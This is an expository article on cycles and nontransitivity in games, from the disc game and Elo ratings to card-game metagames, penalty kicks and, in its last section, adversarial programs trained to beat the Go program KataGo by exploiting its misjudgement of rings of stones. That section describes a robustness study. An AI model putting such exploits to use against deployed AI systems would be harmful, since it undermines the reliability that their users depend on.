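In the last column, the cyclic component, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by 1/6, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the actual results, however, 1 beats 3, and the ranking 1, 2, 3 predicts every winner. For 3 to beat 1, the cyclic component would have to exceed the difference of 4/15 between their ratings. Even so, it accounts for 44 percent of the sum of the squared margins. A cyclic component therefore means only that the margin of 1 over 3 is not the sum of the margins of 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, which can happen without any cycle in who beats whom.

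With *n* strategies, the cyclic component for strategies *i* and *j* is

(1/*n*) Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ + *A*ⱼₖ + *A*ₖᵢ),

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the margin of *i* over *j* and the sum runs over every strategy *k* in the table. It measures how far the pair's results fail to add up, averaged over all possible third parties. In the example, the only third party contributes 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, and a third of that is 1/6.

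The size of the cyclic component depends on how one measures a win. If 1 beat 3 in 94.1 percent of games instead of 60, its odds of winning would be 16 to 1, the product of the 4 to 1 odds in each of the first two pairings. The logarithms of the odds would then add up, and the cyclic component would be zero on that scale. On the scale of winning chances minus one half, it would be about 0.05.

Ratings also depend on which strategies are in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues consider rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of scissors. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, all three ratings are zero in the ordinary game, but adding the copy raises rock's rating to 1/4 and lowers paper's to −1/4. The table now has a transitive component, although the copy adds no new way to play. By contrast, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, that cycle remains whatever the scale and whichever strategies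 are added.

### The disc game

Some games have no transitive component at all. In the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as their standard example, every strategy is a point in a disc. The payoff to a strategy with coordinates (*v*₁, *v*₂) against one with coordinates (*w*₁, *w*₂) is

*v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁.

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first point to the second. A strategy therefore beats every opponent less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to every opponent less than half a turn behind. Each strategy's wins and losses cancel out over the whole disc, so every strategy has a rating of zero. Three points at the same distance from the centre and a third of a turn apart form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Strategies near the rim win and lose by larger margins, and the strategy at the centre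 ties with every opponent.

The best response to any strategy except the centre is a point on the rim, a quarter turn behind it. Once on the rim, a player who keeps switching to the best response to their own last strategy returns to the same point every four switches. Each new strategy beats the one before, but the player makes no overall progress.

The disc game is cyclic, but players might not notice this if only some of its strategies are in use. For example, three points on the rim at 0, 60 and 120 degrees form a ranking, because the first beats the other two and the second beats the third. Adding a point at 240 degrees creates a cycle, because it loses to the one at 120 but beats the one at 0. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) give the general rule in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. If the centre of the disc lies inside a rubber band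 stretched around the points in use, all the points belong to one cycle, and if it lies outside, they form a ranking.

They also prove that any table of winning chances, once converted to log odds, is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. The disc game is therefore a building block for other games as well as an extreme case.

### What a single rating leaves out

Chess organisations and websites rate players with the Elo system or one of its descendants. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the system gives that player a winning chance of

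1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

ignoring draws. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. The system thus assumes that log odds add up, which is a stronger condition than transitivity.

Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even when a correct order exists. In one version of their example, player 1 beats both player 2 and player 3 in 51 percent of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 99 percent, so the correct order is 1, 2, 3. But if everyone plays everyone equally often, player 2 wins far more games than player 1 and so gets a higher Elo rating.

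They fix this by giving each player two numbers, one for strength and one for consistency. The stronger player is the favourite, and the log odds of winning are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistency. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Player 1 would have high strength and very low consistency. Two numbers per player can also describe a cycle, but they then no longer represent strength and consistency. In one test on a purely cyclic game, Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the win probabilities and tried to predict them. Elo ratings were typically off by about 28 percentage points, and the two-number model by less than 0.2.

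Another problem is that long-run Elo ratings depend on who plays whom if log odds are not additive, as Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in three games out of four. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to 191 Elo points, so if A and C each play only B, A's rating will settle around 191 points above B's, and B's around 191 above C's. The ratings then predict that A would beat C nine times in ten, but C beats A three times in four. If A and B each play only C, B is rated highest and A lowest. If all three pairs meet equally often, the ratings are equal.

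Hamilton and colleagues prove that any fixed schedule connecting all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which no player gains or loses points on average. The ratings can therefore look stable even when another schedule would have produced a different ranking.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy have a common shape. People want practice to make them better, which requires a strong transitive component. They also like a choice of styles with different strengths and weaknesses, which allows cycles among players of similar skill. The researchers hypothesized that style matters less among the best players, because few strategies are good enough to compete at that level. Cycling is also limited among the weakest players, because few strategies are bad enough to lose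 to nearly everything. If height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that level, the game is shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

In an idealized version, strategies fall into layers. Each strategy beats everything in lower layers, and cycles occur only within a layer. Real games don't fit this structure exactly, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a procedure called Nash clustering. It finds an equilibrium of the whole table and puts the strategies that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies and repeats the process until none are left. If there are several equilibria, the procedure picks the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. Earlier clusters indicate greater skill, and larger clusters indicate more cycling.

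For example, if three strategies beat one another like rock, paper and scissors and a fourth loses to all of them, the procedure produces a cluster of three followed by a cluster of one. The three strategies with margins of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 fall into three clusters of one, because strategy 1 beats the other two and strategy 2 beats strategy 3. Nash clustering therefore shows no cycling among them, even though the cyclic component is large.

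The order of the clusters means that if two of them play each other and each uses its best mixture, the earlier one at least breaks even. Some members of the later cluster may still beat some members of the earlier one.

Ties can make a cluster large even if it contains no cycles. Perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw with one another, so the first cluster can contain many strategies, none of which beats another. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that picking the most even equilibrium may make the top of the shape wider than necessary.

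### A cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in Go

The hypothesis predicts very long cycles among mediocre strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that such cycles exist in a large class of games, and that Go has one with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

The proof constructs the strategies by giving each an identity number and fixing the winner of every pair in a table. Each strategy encodes its own number in its opening moves and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both then look up the result in the table, and the one listed as the loser loses on purpose. The results form a cycle if the table has every strategy beat those with lower numbers, except that the lowest beats the highest.

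The number of strategies depends on how much information the players can exchange while either could still win or lose. A Go board has 361 points. If each player keeps to one half and they leave the centre empty, each can fill 180 points without capturing any stones. Each player can encode a message in the order they fill their points. There are 180 × 179 × … × 1 possible orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits, and so at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ identity numbers. After 360 moves, Black either resigns or takes the centre and wins, according to the table.

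The same method guarantees at least 5.58 bits in tic-tac-toe, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies, and at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes of a video game such as StarCraft. The actual cycles can be longer. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has a cycle of three, but the theorem guarantees only one strategy because the game allows no signalling before the decisive move.

The proof establishes that the cycle exists, but not that it matters to anyone trying to win at Go. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play such strategies. The construction also works for any table of results, so it also proves that Go has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in a perfect ranking. It shows that a long game has so many strategies that some subset of them will fit almost any pattern.

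Czarnecki and colleagues also applied the method to tic-tac-toe strategies that look a fixed number of moves ahead. The guaranteed cycle became shorter as that number increased. This is closer to evidence for the spinning top, since it suggests that competent play limits such cycles.

### Nine games and some exceptions

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on actual results from tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 × 3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, and the video game StarCraft II. Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that differ in behaviour, so they had to sample them.

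For each board game, the researchers created 2,000 programs by varying the search method, its depth and the random choices it made beyond that depth. They designed 900 of these to lose. Every pair played twice, once in each seat, and about 1,000 programs per game remained after the researchers removed duplicates. For StarCraft II, they used the results of matches between 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, a program built by the AI company DeepMind.

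In all nine games, the largest clusters were at middling levels of skill. Several games that researchers invented or use mainly for study did not fit this pattern. The disc game has no skill dimension, and a purely additive game has no cycles, so its shape has no width. In Colonel Blotto, where two players each divide a number of units among several fields and try to outnumber the other on as many as possible, the clusters kept growing as skill increased. The fields are interchangeable, so an unpredictable player has to choose at random among all rearrangements of a good plan. Ten units split into 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, can be arranged across five fields in 120 ways. Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, behaved much like Blotto.

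The sampling may have influenced the shape. The programs that tried to lose were included to reveal the lower half of the spinning top. None of the AlphaStar agents tried to lose, but the earliest ones did badly against nearly all the others because the training process made later agents specifically to beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues say that a more even sample of StarCraft strategies would probably have given the shape a wide base instead of a narrow one.

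Their paper also contains a random game that has no styles with particular strengths and weaknesses but is still shaped like a spinning top. Each strategy has a skill drawn from a bell curve, and the margin between two strategies is the difference in their skills plus a random number specific to that pair. Most strategies have middling skill, so there are many close pairs in the middle whose order the random numbers can reverse, and few at either end. The shape is therefore weak evidence for the explanation that players of middling skill have more styles to choose from. In a further test, adding noise to the results of a purely additive game also made its clusters larger. Errors from playing too few games could have the same effect.

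In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) drew games as networks, with arrows from each strategy to those that players would tend to switch to. They found a strongly transitive order among versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but more complicated relations among similarly strong agents in a simulated soccer game. Games whose networks had cycles also tended to be harder to solve. In one set of artificial games with ten strategies, nine formed a ranking and the tenth closed a cycle. A standard algorithm needed more steps to find the equilibrium of these games than of games with a complete ranking.

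### Human players grouped by rating

Programs may not play like people. The chess program Stockfish, for example, imitates weak human players poorly even when it can look only a few moves ahead. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, therefore looked for the spinning top in human games. They drew on over a billion games from the websites Lichess and FICS, but sampled only 120,000 Lichess games per month.

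A complete chess strategy is far too complicated to infer from a player's games, and most pairs of players have never met. Sanjaya and colleagues therefore divided the rating scale into bands and treated each band as a single strategy. For each pair of bands, they averaged the first band's results against the second when playing White, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. They did the same for its games as Black, then took the mean of the two averages to cancel out White's advantage. Where there were no games, they used the result that the Elo formula predicts.

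The Nash clusters were largest, and cycles of three most numerous, at ratings between 1300 and 1700. This held for Lichess games in every year from 2013 to 2020 and for FICS games in 2019. Most players' ratings are also in that range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because they have to learn to beat so many styles, and recommend studying a greater variety of openings.

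The tables are poorly suited to answering that question, because grouping players by rating can hide the cycles that the explanation requires. Suppose three openings beat one another in a cycle and a third of the players in every band favour each one. Averaging over a band then cancels out the effects of the openings, and the cycle doesn't appear in the table. If the table does show a cycle, with the 1450s beating the 1460s, the 1460s beating the 1470s and the 1470s beating the 1450s, it is hard to say what style each band represents.

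Chance is a more likely source of such cycles. If two bands are 10 points apart, the Elo formula gives the higher one an average result of only 0.03 per game. Over 100 games, luck typically shifts the average by about 0.1, so the lower band will come out ahead nearly 40 percent of the time. Entries filled in from the formula always favour the higher band, so the lower band can come out ahead only in entries based on actual games. Sanjaya and colleagues report no test of whether their tables contain more cycles than chance would produce. The peak recurs year after year, but this does not rule out chance, because the same source of error could recur too. It would be more informative to know whether the same bands formed the same cycles each year.

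Cycles are also not needed to explain why so many players are rated between 1300 and 1700. Most people have moderate skill, and chess websites typically give every newcomer the same starting rating.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found the most cycling at middling ratings. It used just over 10,000 games from the website PlayOK, which is very few for such a table. Even 50 rating bands would give 1,225 pairs of bands, with an average of about four games per pair for each assignment of colours. Some entries would come from a handful of games and others from the Elo formula.

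### Cycles that arise by chance

If there are no ties, three equally good players who all play one another will appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight equally likely combinations of winners are cycles. Adding games to each match does not change this. Eight such players would form 56 trios, of which 14 on average would look cyclic, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the players countered one another's styles.

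False cycles are also common when there is a true ranking but the players are close. Suppose A beats B in 55 percent of games, B beats C in 55 percent, and A beats C in 60 percent. If each pair plays 25 games and the winner is whoever wins more, the results will form a cycle about 15 percent of the time. With 1,001 games per pair, the probability is less than one in a million. A real cycle becomes clearer with more games.

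Li and colleagues trained a Xiangqi program with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play, and report a cycle among three successive versions. The first beat the second in 62 percent of games, the second beat the third in 54 percent, and the third beat the first in 63 percent. (The diagram shows this cycle, though the accompanying text misnames the winner of the last pairing.) Each pair played at least 100 games. The results of 62 and 63 percent would be unlikely if the players were equal, but an evenly matched player wins 54 or more games out of 100 about 24 percent of the time, leaving draws aside. Because a cycle requires all three results to hold, the evidence for it is no stronger than the evidence for the 54 percent result. It is weaker still if the researchers compared many versions and picked out these three.

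One way to check for false cycles is to fit a model with no true cycles, simulate the same schedule of games many times, and count the cycles that appear by chance. If the real results contain no more cycles than the simulations, there is no reason to think any of them are genuine. Counting cycles is different from testing whether log odds add up. If A beats B in 51 percent of games, B beats C in 51 percent, and A beats C in 99 percent, the log odds don't add up, but the players still have a clear ranking.

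The number of games also mattered in Bertrand and colleagues' study of individual human players, which used 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated players and 1.7 million StarCraft tournament games. They fitted their model, which gives each player two numbers, to pairs who had met often, and gradually raised the minimum number of games per pair. The chess results were fully transitive when they included only pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft remained less transitive than chess even with more than 200 games per pair, so small samples are a less likely explanation for its nontransitivity.

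These results describe only the largest pattern in each table, so smaller cycles could remain. They also come from strong players, among whom the spinning-top hypothesis predicts little cycling. A ranking of players also does not imply a ranking of strategies. StarCraft players choose among three armies, called races, and Bertrand and colleagues pooled each player's games regardless of race. A player who is good at choosing the right counter can have a steady record against everyone, even if the strategies beat one another in a cycle.

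## How popular strategies are displaced in card games, video games and sport

In many games, players commit to a strategy before the match starts. Card players build a deck from a large pool of cards, and players of team video games pick characters. The best choice depends on what opponents are likely to bring. Players call this the metagame, or "the meta", though Kokkinakis, York and colleagues (2021), in *Metagaming and metagames in Esports*, point out that the word has no agreed definition. It once referred to everything surrounding a game, and in competitive video gaming it now usually means whichever strategy is popular and seems best. Here it means both the changing mix of strategies players bring to a game and the choice of strategy in response to that mix.

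A deck's success in a given metagame follows from a formula in *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019). If *P*(*j*) is the share of opponents who play deck *j*, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the chance that deck *i* beats deck *j*, then deck *i* has an overall win rate of

*W*ᵢ = Σ *P*(*j*)*W*ᵢⱼ.

A deck can therefore start losing without any change to its cards, because opponents have switched to decks that beat it.

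### One turnover with three decks

Suppose deck A beats deck B in 60 percent of games, B beats C in 55 percent, and C beats A in 70 percent. The table shows how each deck does as players switch decks.

| Shares of A, B and C | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15%, 70%, 15%** | 54.0% | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| **50%, 35%, 15%** | 50.5% | 45.8% | 58.3% |
| **5%, 25%, 70%** | 38.5% | 53.0% | 49.8% |
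| **1/7, 4/7, 2/7** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At first most players use deck B, so deck A, which beats it, has the best win rate and players switch to it. Once A is common, deck C, which beats A, does best and players switch again. When few players still use A, C has few easy opponents. B then has the best win rate, and the cycle can start again.

In the last row, nobody gains by switching. To find these shares, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of the three decks. A's win rate exceeds one half by 0.10*b* − 0.20*c*, B's by 0.05*c* − 0.10*a*, and C's by 0.20*a* − 0.05*b*. All three differences are zero only if *b* is twice *c* and *c* is twice *a*, so the shares are 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7.

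Each deck's equilibrium share is proportional to how far the winner's rate exceeds 50 percent in the match between the other two. C beats A 70 percent of the time, A beats B 60 percent and B beats C 55 percent, so the shares of B, C and A are in the ratio 20 to 10 to 5. The most played deck need not have the best record. B is twice as common as C at equilibrium, although against equal numbers of the other two decks B would win only 47.5 percent of its games and C would win 57.5 percent.

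Strengthening a deck can make it rarer. If designers changed C so that it beat A 80 percent of the time, C's equilibrium share would fall from 29 to 22 percent, A's would fall from 14 to 11 percent, and B's would rise from 57 to 67 percent.

The success of a counter-strategy also depends on how it does against the other strategies in use. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) makes this point about *Magic: The Gathering*, where it is generally easy to build a deck that beats one rival, but such a deck will not do well against random opponents. For example, a deck that wins 60 percent of games against the most popular deck and 40 percent against all others will win more than half its games overall only if more than half its opponents play the most popular deck.

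### Pokémon decks in early 2026

In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), Ramos and Soria analysed results from Pokémon card tournaments with at least 50 players, held between 29 January and 19 February 2026. They covered the 14 most common decks, which made up 69.5 percent of the field, and verified their calculations in the proof-checking language Lean. The table shows seven of the decks. The equilibrium shares come from a version of the game they adjusted so that one deck's gain is always the other's loss.

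| Deck | Share of the field | Win rate against the 14 decks | Equilibrium share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dragapult Dusknoir** | 15.5% | 46.7% | 0% |
| **Gholdengo Lunatone** | 9.9% | 47.8% | 9.1% |
| **Grimmsnarl Froslass** | 5.1% | 52.7% | 34.3% |
| **Mega Absol Box** | 5.0% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| **Gardevoir** | 4.6% | 49.9% | 4.3% |
| **Charizard Noctowl** | 4.3% | 45.7% | 10.2% |
| **Raging Bolt Ogerpon** | 3.3% | 47.9% | 29.4% |

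Dragapult beat Charizard in 64.1 percent of games, Charizard beat Gardevoir in 55.8 percent, and Gardevoir beat Dragapult in 62.7 percent. Charizard's edge over Gardevoir is the least certain part of this cycle. For pairs of decks with only about 100 games, the margin of error is about 9 points, which is enough to reverse an edge of that size.

Raging Bolt shows how a deck with an ordinary record can have a large equilibrium share. It won 47.9 percent of its games against the actual field but 67.3 percent against Mega Absol, which in turn beat Grimmsnarl 62.1 percent of the time. In a field with many Grimmsnarl decks, Mega Absol would spread unless there were enough Raging Bolt decks to stop it.

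Dragapult was the most played deck but won less than half the time, which Ramos and Soria call a "popularity paradox". They count a tie as a third of a win, which lowers the average win rate of the 14 decks, weighted by their shares, to 48.0 percent, so Dragapult was only 1.3 points below average. A modest difference in skill between its players and others could account for that gap. Ramos and Soria acknowledge that players may reasonably choose a deck because they know it well, already own the cards, or want consistent results over a long tournament.

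Dragapult's absence from the equilibrium is less certain than its below-average record. Ramos and Soria calculate that the deck would stay out of the equilibrium even if every win rate were off by up to about 2 percentage points, which they describe as several times the sampling error. But their margins of error range from 1.8 to 9 points. When they varied the win rates at random within those margins 10,000 times, Dragapult entered the equilibrium in 22 percent of cases, and the equilibrium contained exactly the original set of decks in only 2 percent.

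Ramos and Soria also used the replicator equation to predict which decks would gain players, and checked three of the predictions against trends one day after the period ended. Mega Absol and Gardevoir were rising, as predicted. Grimmsnarl was falling despite having the best win rate, which they attribute to the rise of Mega Absol. If they are right, Grimmsnarl's counter was displacing it before it could become popular. But one day's trends for three decks are weak evidence, and three weeks of data cannot show whether displaced decks return.

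### Three years of Hearthstone

A longer record exists for the online card game Hearthstone. *Information theory and player archetype choice in Hearthstone* (Zuparic, Khuu and Zach, 2020) studied 166 types of deck from December 2016 to December 2019, using weekly reports that each drew on tens of thousands of games. It measured the variety of decks by entropy, which is higher when players use more types of deck and are spread more evenly among them.

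Most changes in entropy came immediately after the publisher had released, retired or altered cards. Variety typically rose sharply as players experimented, then fell as they settled on the decks that worked. Two major releases, in December 2018 and April 2019, however, reduced variety until smaller updates encouraged players to experiment again.

When a publisher weakens one deck, the change can also affect other decks, because a deck's success depends on which opponents it faces. In July 2017, an update weakened a card called The Crystal Core, and Crystal Rogue, the deck that relied on it, disappeared. Token Druid had done very well against Crystal Rogue, so it lost a favourable opponent and eventually disappeared too. Jade Druid, which had done badly against Crystal Rogue, became more popular.

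Some decks disappeared permanently because the publisher changed which cards were allowed. In April 2017, it added 135 cards and barred 208 older ones from the standard format. A deck called Malygos Druid lost two important cards and disappeared. This doesn't show whether players had found a counter to it. The deck could not return to the standard format in its old form while those cards were barred.

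Zuparic and colleagues also tested how far players' past experience explained their choices. In their model, players favour decks that were popular in the previous period or that beat the deck they were using, and are twice as likely to choose a deck from the same character class. For most periods, the model accounted for about 20 percent of the uncertainty in which decks people played. This share dropped after major releases but changed little after small updates. It doesn't measure how much of the turnover came from players countering one another, because it depends on the formulas the researchers chose and because a popular deck can also attract players who are merely copying what they see.

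Entropy is poor at detecting cycles because it ignores which decks are popular. A field with 50 percent A, 35 percent B and 15 percent C has the same entropy as one with 50 percent C, 35 percent A and 15 percent B. Each deck could become the most popular in turn without changing the entropy. Player-driven cycles could therefore still occur during the quieter periods between updates.

More recent data show that the conditions for turnover still exist in Hearthstone. In a snapshot from January 2024, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rates Treant Druid well above every other deck but identifies the lower-rated Aggro Paladin as an effective counter. A single snapshot cannot show whether players later switched decks.

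### Patches that follow popularity

Designers' updates, or patches, would be easier to separate from players' adaptation if they were unrelated to it. *Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches* (2022) treats patches as an outside cause of changes in behaviour in League of Legends and Dota 2, because players consciously respond to them to stay competitive. Treating patches as an outside cause is more plausible for their timing than for their contents.

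In League of Legends, two teams of five pick characters called champions and can ban others from the game. The publisher, Riot Games, alters the champions and runs the annual World Championship. Under criteria it published in 2020, Riot weakens a champion at major international events once teams have picked or banned it in 90 percent of games during one patch (game update), or 80 percent during two patches in a row.

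*When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (Kwak, 2026) examines the 1,097 games of all ten championships from 2016 to 2025 and 1,090 changes to champions in 40 patches. A language model used the patch notes to classify each change as strengthening the champion, weakening it or doing neither, and its classifications matched Kwak's for 89 percent of a sample of 120 changes. Teams picked or banned weakened champions 12.6 percentage points less often at the championships than in the preceding regional games, and strengthened champions 7.8 points more often.

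These shifts probably overstate the effect of the patches, because Riot tends to weaken champions at the height of their popularity, when they are likely to decline anyway as teams find counters or as chance fluctuations even out. It is just as easy to credit opposing players for a decline that a patch caused. Counters and patches both penalize success, so a champion's popularity can rise and fall in much the same way under either.

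A weakened champion stays in the game and can become popular again, especially if a later patch strengthens it, whereas a rotation may remove a deck's cards. Kwak compares each championship only with the games just before it, so the comparison does not show whether displaced champions return in later years. A longer comparison would have to allow for rule changes. In 2025, for example, teams could not pick a champion that either side had already picked in the series, so they needed a wider selection whatever their opponents did.

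Designers cannot always predict the result of a patch. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) cites the "Juggernaut" patch in League of Legends, which caused major shifts that the designers had not intended.

### Counters, discoveries and imitation

*A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* describes a process in which players invent a counter to the dominant strategy, and the counter becomes dominant and is countered in turn. It also says that the process can stall if one strategy is better than all the others. Even if the process continues, old decks may stay obsolete, which would make it an arms race rather than a cycle.

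Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from usage figures alone, because in both a newer deck replaces a popular one. In a player-driven cycle, each deck's chances of beating the others must stay about the same while the decks' shares of play change in the order in which they counter one another, and an old deck must become successful again under the same rules. None of the three studies documents such a return. Researchers could look for one with a time-shift test, in which they play old deck lists against later fields without changing the cards.

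A deck can also spread by imitation, because a famous player won with it or because its list is easy to find. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) modelled the move choices of leading chess players over decades as a form of cultural evolution, including the influence of how common a move already was. Chess has no publisher regularly changing its pieces, so a change in fashion among openings cannot come from a patch, but it may come from a discovery that makes an old line unplayable rather than from a cycle.

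### Penalty kicks

Football's penalty kick has been a stable game for much longer than any of these. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, less time than a goalkeeper needs to react and move, so both players have to choose a side at the same time. The game is a version of matching pennies in which the goalkeeper tries to match the kicker's choice, but the payoffs are unequal because kickers have a stronger side.

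Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from 1995 to 2000, mostly from the Italian, Spanish and English leagues. A right-footed kicker's natural side is the goalkeeper's right, and a left-footed kicker's is the goalkeeper's left. Palacios-Huerta counted the few kicks to the centre with those to the natural side. Kickers scored at the following rates:

| | Goalkeeper chooses the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper chooses the kicker's natural side |
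|---|---|---|
| **Kick to the weaker side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kick to the natural side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

In equilibrium, goalkeepers should choose the kicker's weaker side 42.0 percent of the time, and they chose it 42.3 percent of the time. Kickers should choose it 38.5 percent of the time, and they chose it 40.0 percent. As with the three decks, the more common option need not be more successful. Among kickers with at least 30 penalties, 60 percent of kicks went to the natural side, but the scoring rate there was only slightly higher, at 82.7 percent compared with 81.1 percent on the weaker side.

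The totals could agree closely even if every player were predictable. If 40 percent of kickers always chose their weaker side and the rest never did, the overall shares would still match, but goalkeepers who kept records could exploit each kicker. Palacios-Huerta therefore also tested 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers individually. Three of the 42 had significantly different success rates on the two sides at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about two.

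In the individual tests, even a large difference can fail to reach statistical significance. One kicker scored with 93 percent of kicks to the weaker side and 69 percent to the natural side. With only 40 kicks in all, this difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. The combined tests are stronger evidence, and they also showed no significant departure from equal success.

The order of choices also matters, because a player who uses the right proportions can still be predictable from one kick to the next. Palacios-Huerta found no sign that players' choices depended on their own previous choices, their opponents' choices or past results. Students playing rock-paper-scissors in the laboratory, however, tended to repeat a winning move. Palacios-Huerta also cites a study by Mark Walker and John Wooders in which top tennis players won about equally often with each direction of serve,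 but switched direction too often for the order to be random.

Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose studied a smaller set of penalties in 2002. Most of their players took part in five or fewer, so they tested predictions about groups of players instead of individuals. Palacios-Huerta reports that both data sets support the basic predictions. *Game Plan* (2020) analysed 12,399 penalties from 2011 to 2017 and confirmed several earlier results. According to *Stop Guessing* (2025), that analysis also found that the recommended mixture depends on the players' styles, so a single table of average scoring rates does not give every kicker the best advice.

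Equilibrium is easier to reach in penalty kicks than in card games because players have essentially two options, can switch sides easily, and can study their opponents' past penalties on television. Hearthstone players in September 2018 could build about 4 × 10⁷² different decks. They also had to obtain the cards and learn to play them, and new cards could make that work obsolete. Two major sets came out between April and August 2017.

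## Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

In Go, unlike in penalty kicks, players take turns and see the whole board, so perfect play would need no randomness. But nobody can compute perfect play on a full-size board, so a program can beat every known opponent and still have an undiscovered weakness. One way to look for such a weakness is to train a second program solely to beat the first. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

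### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

KataGo learns by self-play, training against its current self or recent copies. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the suggested moves. Search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined, and more visits make the program stronger.

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it started from random play, it first faced older versions of KataGo with little or no search, then stronger ones once it won often enough.

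The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead on points, which ended the game. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The team then barred KataGo from passing too early and repeated the training, and the new adversary learned to exploit a different weakness. It won 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human, and 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million. Training the new adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

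Yet the adversary is bad at Go. Most amateurs can beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats them. The team wanted this nontransitive result because an adversary that also beat good human players might have been better at Go than KataGo. Suppose a game's only strategies are to choose an amateur, the adversary or KataGo to play. If the amateur always beats the adversary and always loses to KataGo, the equilibrium is to choose the amateur 32 percent of the time and each program 34 percent.

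The spinning-top hypothesis predicts that cycles are rare among the best players, and Wang and colleagues present their result as a counterexample. The earlier tests of the hypothesis were very unlikely to find such a result because they used Go boards of 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 points. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks of this kind worked only on boards of at least 11 × 11. The earlier tests also sampled ordinary search programs, none of which had trained to beat one particular opponent.

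### Rings of stones

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo evaluates the danger incorrectly and does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it. A person could capture the small group inside, which would free some of the points next to the ring.

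Tseng and colleagues showed how much the ring matters by giving their own program two positions on an 11 × 11 board, both winning for Black. In the position with the ring, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent. Swapping one stone broke the ring, and the estimate fell to 1.7 percent, which was about right. Searching four times as much also corrected most of the error, lowering the estimate for the original position to 6.5 percent.

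The attack also works against Go programs that other teams trained, and people can learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on both research teams, studied the adversaries' games and then beat several programs without computer help. Access to KataGo's network helped the researchers find the weakness, but an opponent can exploit it without that access.

### Training on the attack

New adversaries beat all three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested: training on positions from the attack, alternating rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of neural network.

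| Program under attack | Adversary | Adversary's win rate (program's visits per move) |
|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, 2022, no defence** | Original ring attack | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) |
| **KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions** | Retrained ring attack | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| **KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions** | Gift attack | 91% (512) |
| **KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions** | Attack with a larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
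| **Defender after nine rounds** | Ninth-round attacker | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| **Defender after nine rounds** | Separately trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| **New type of network** | Retrained ring attack | 78% (65,536) |

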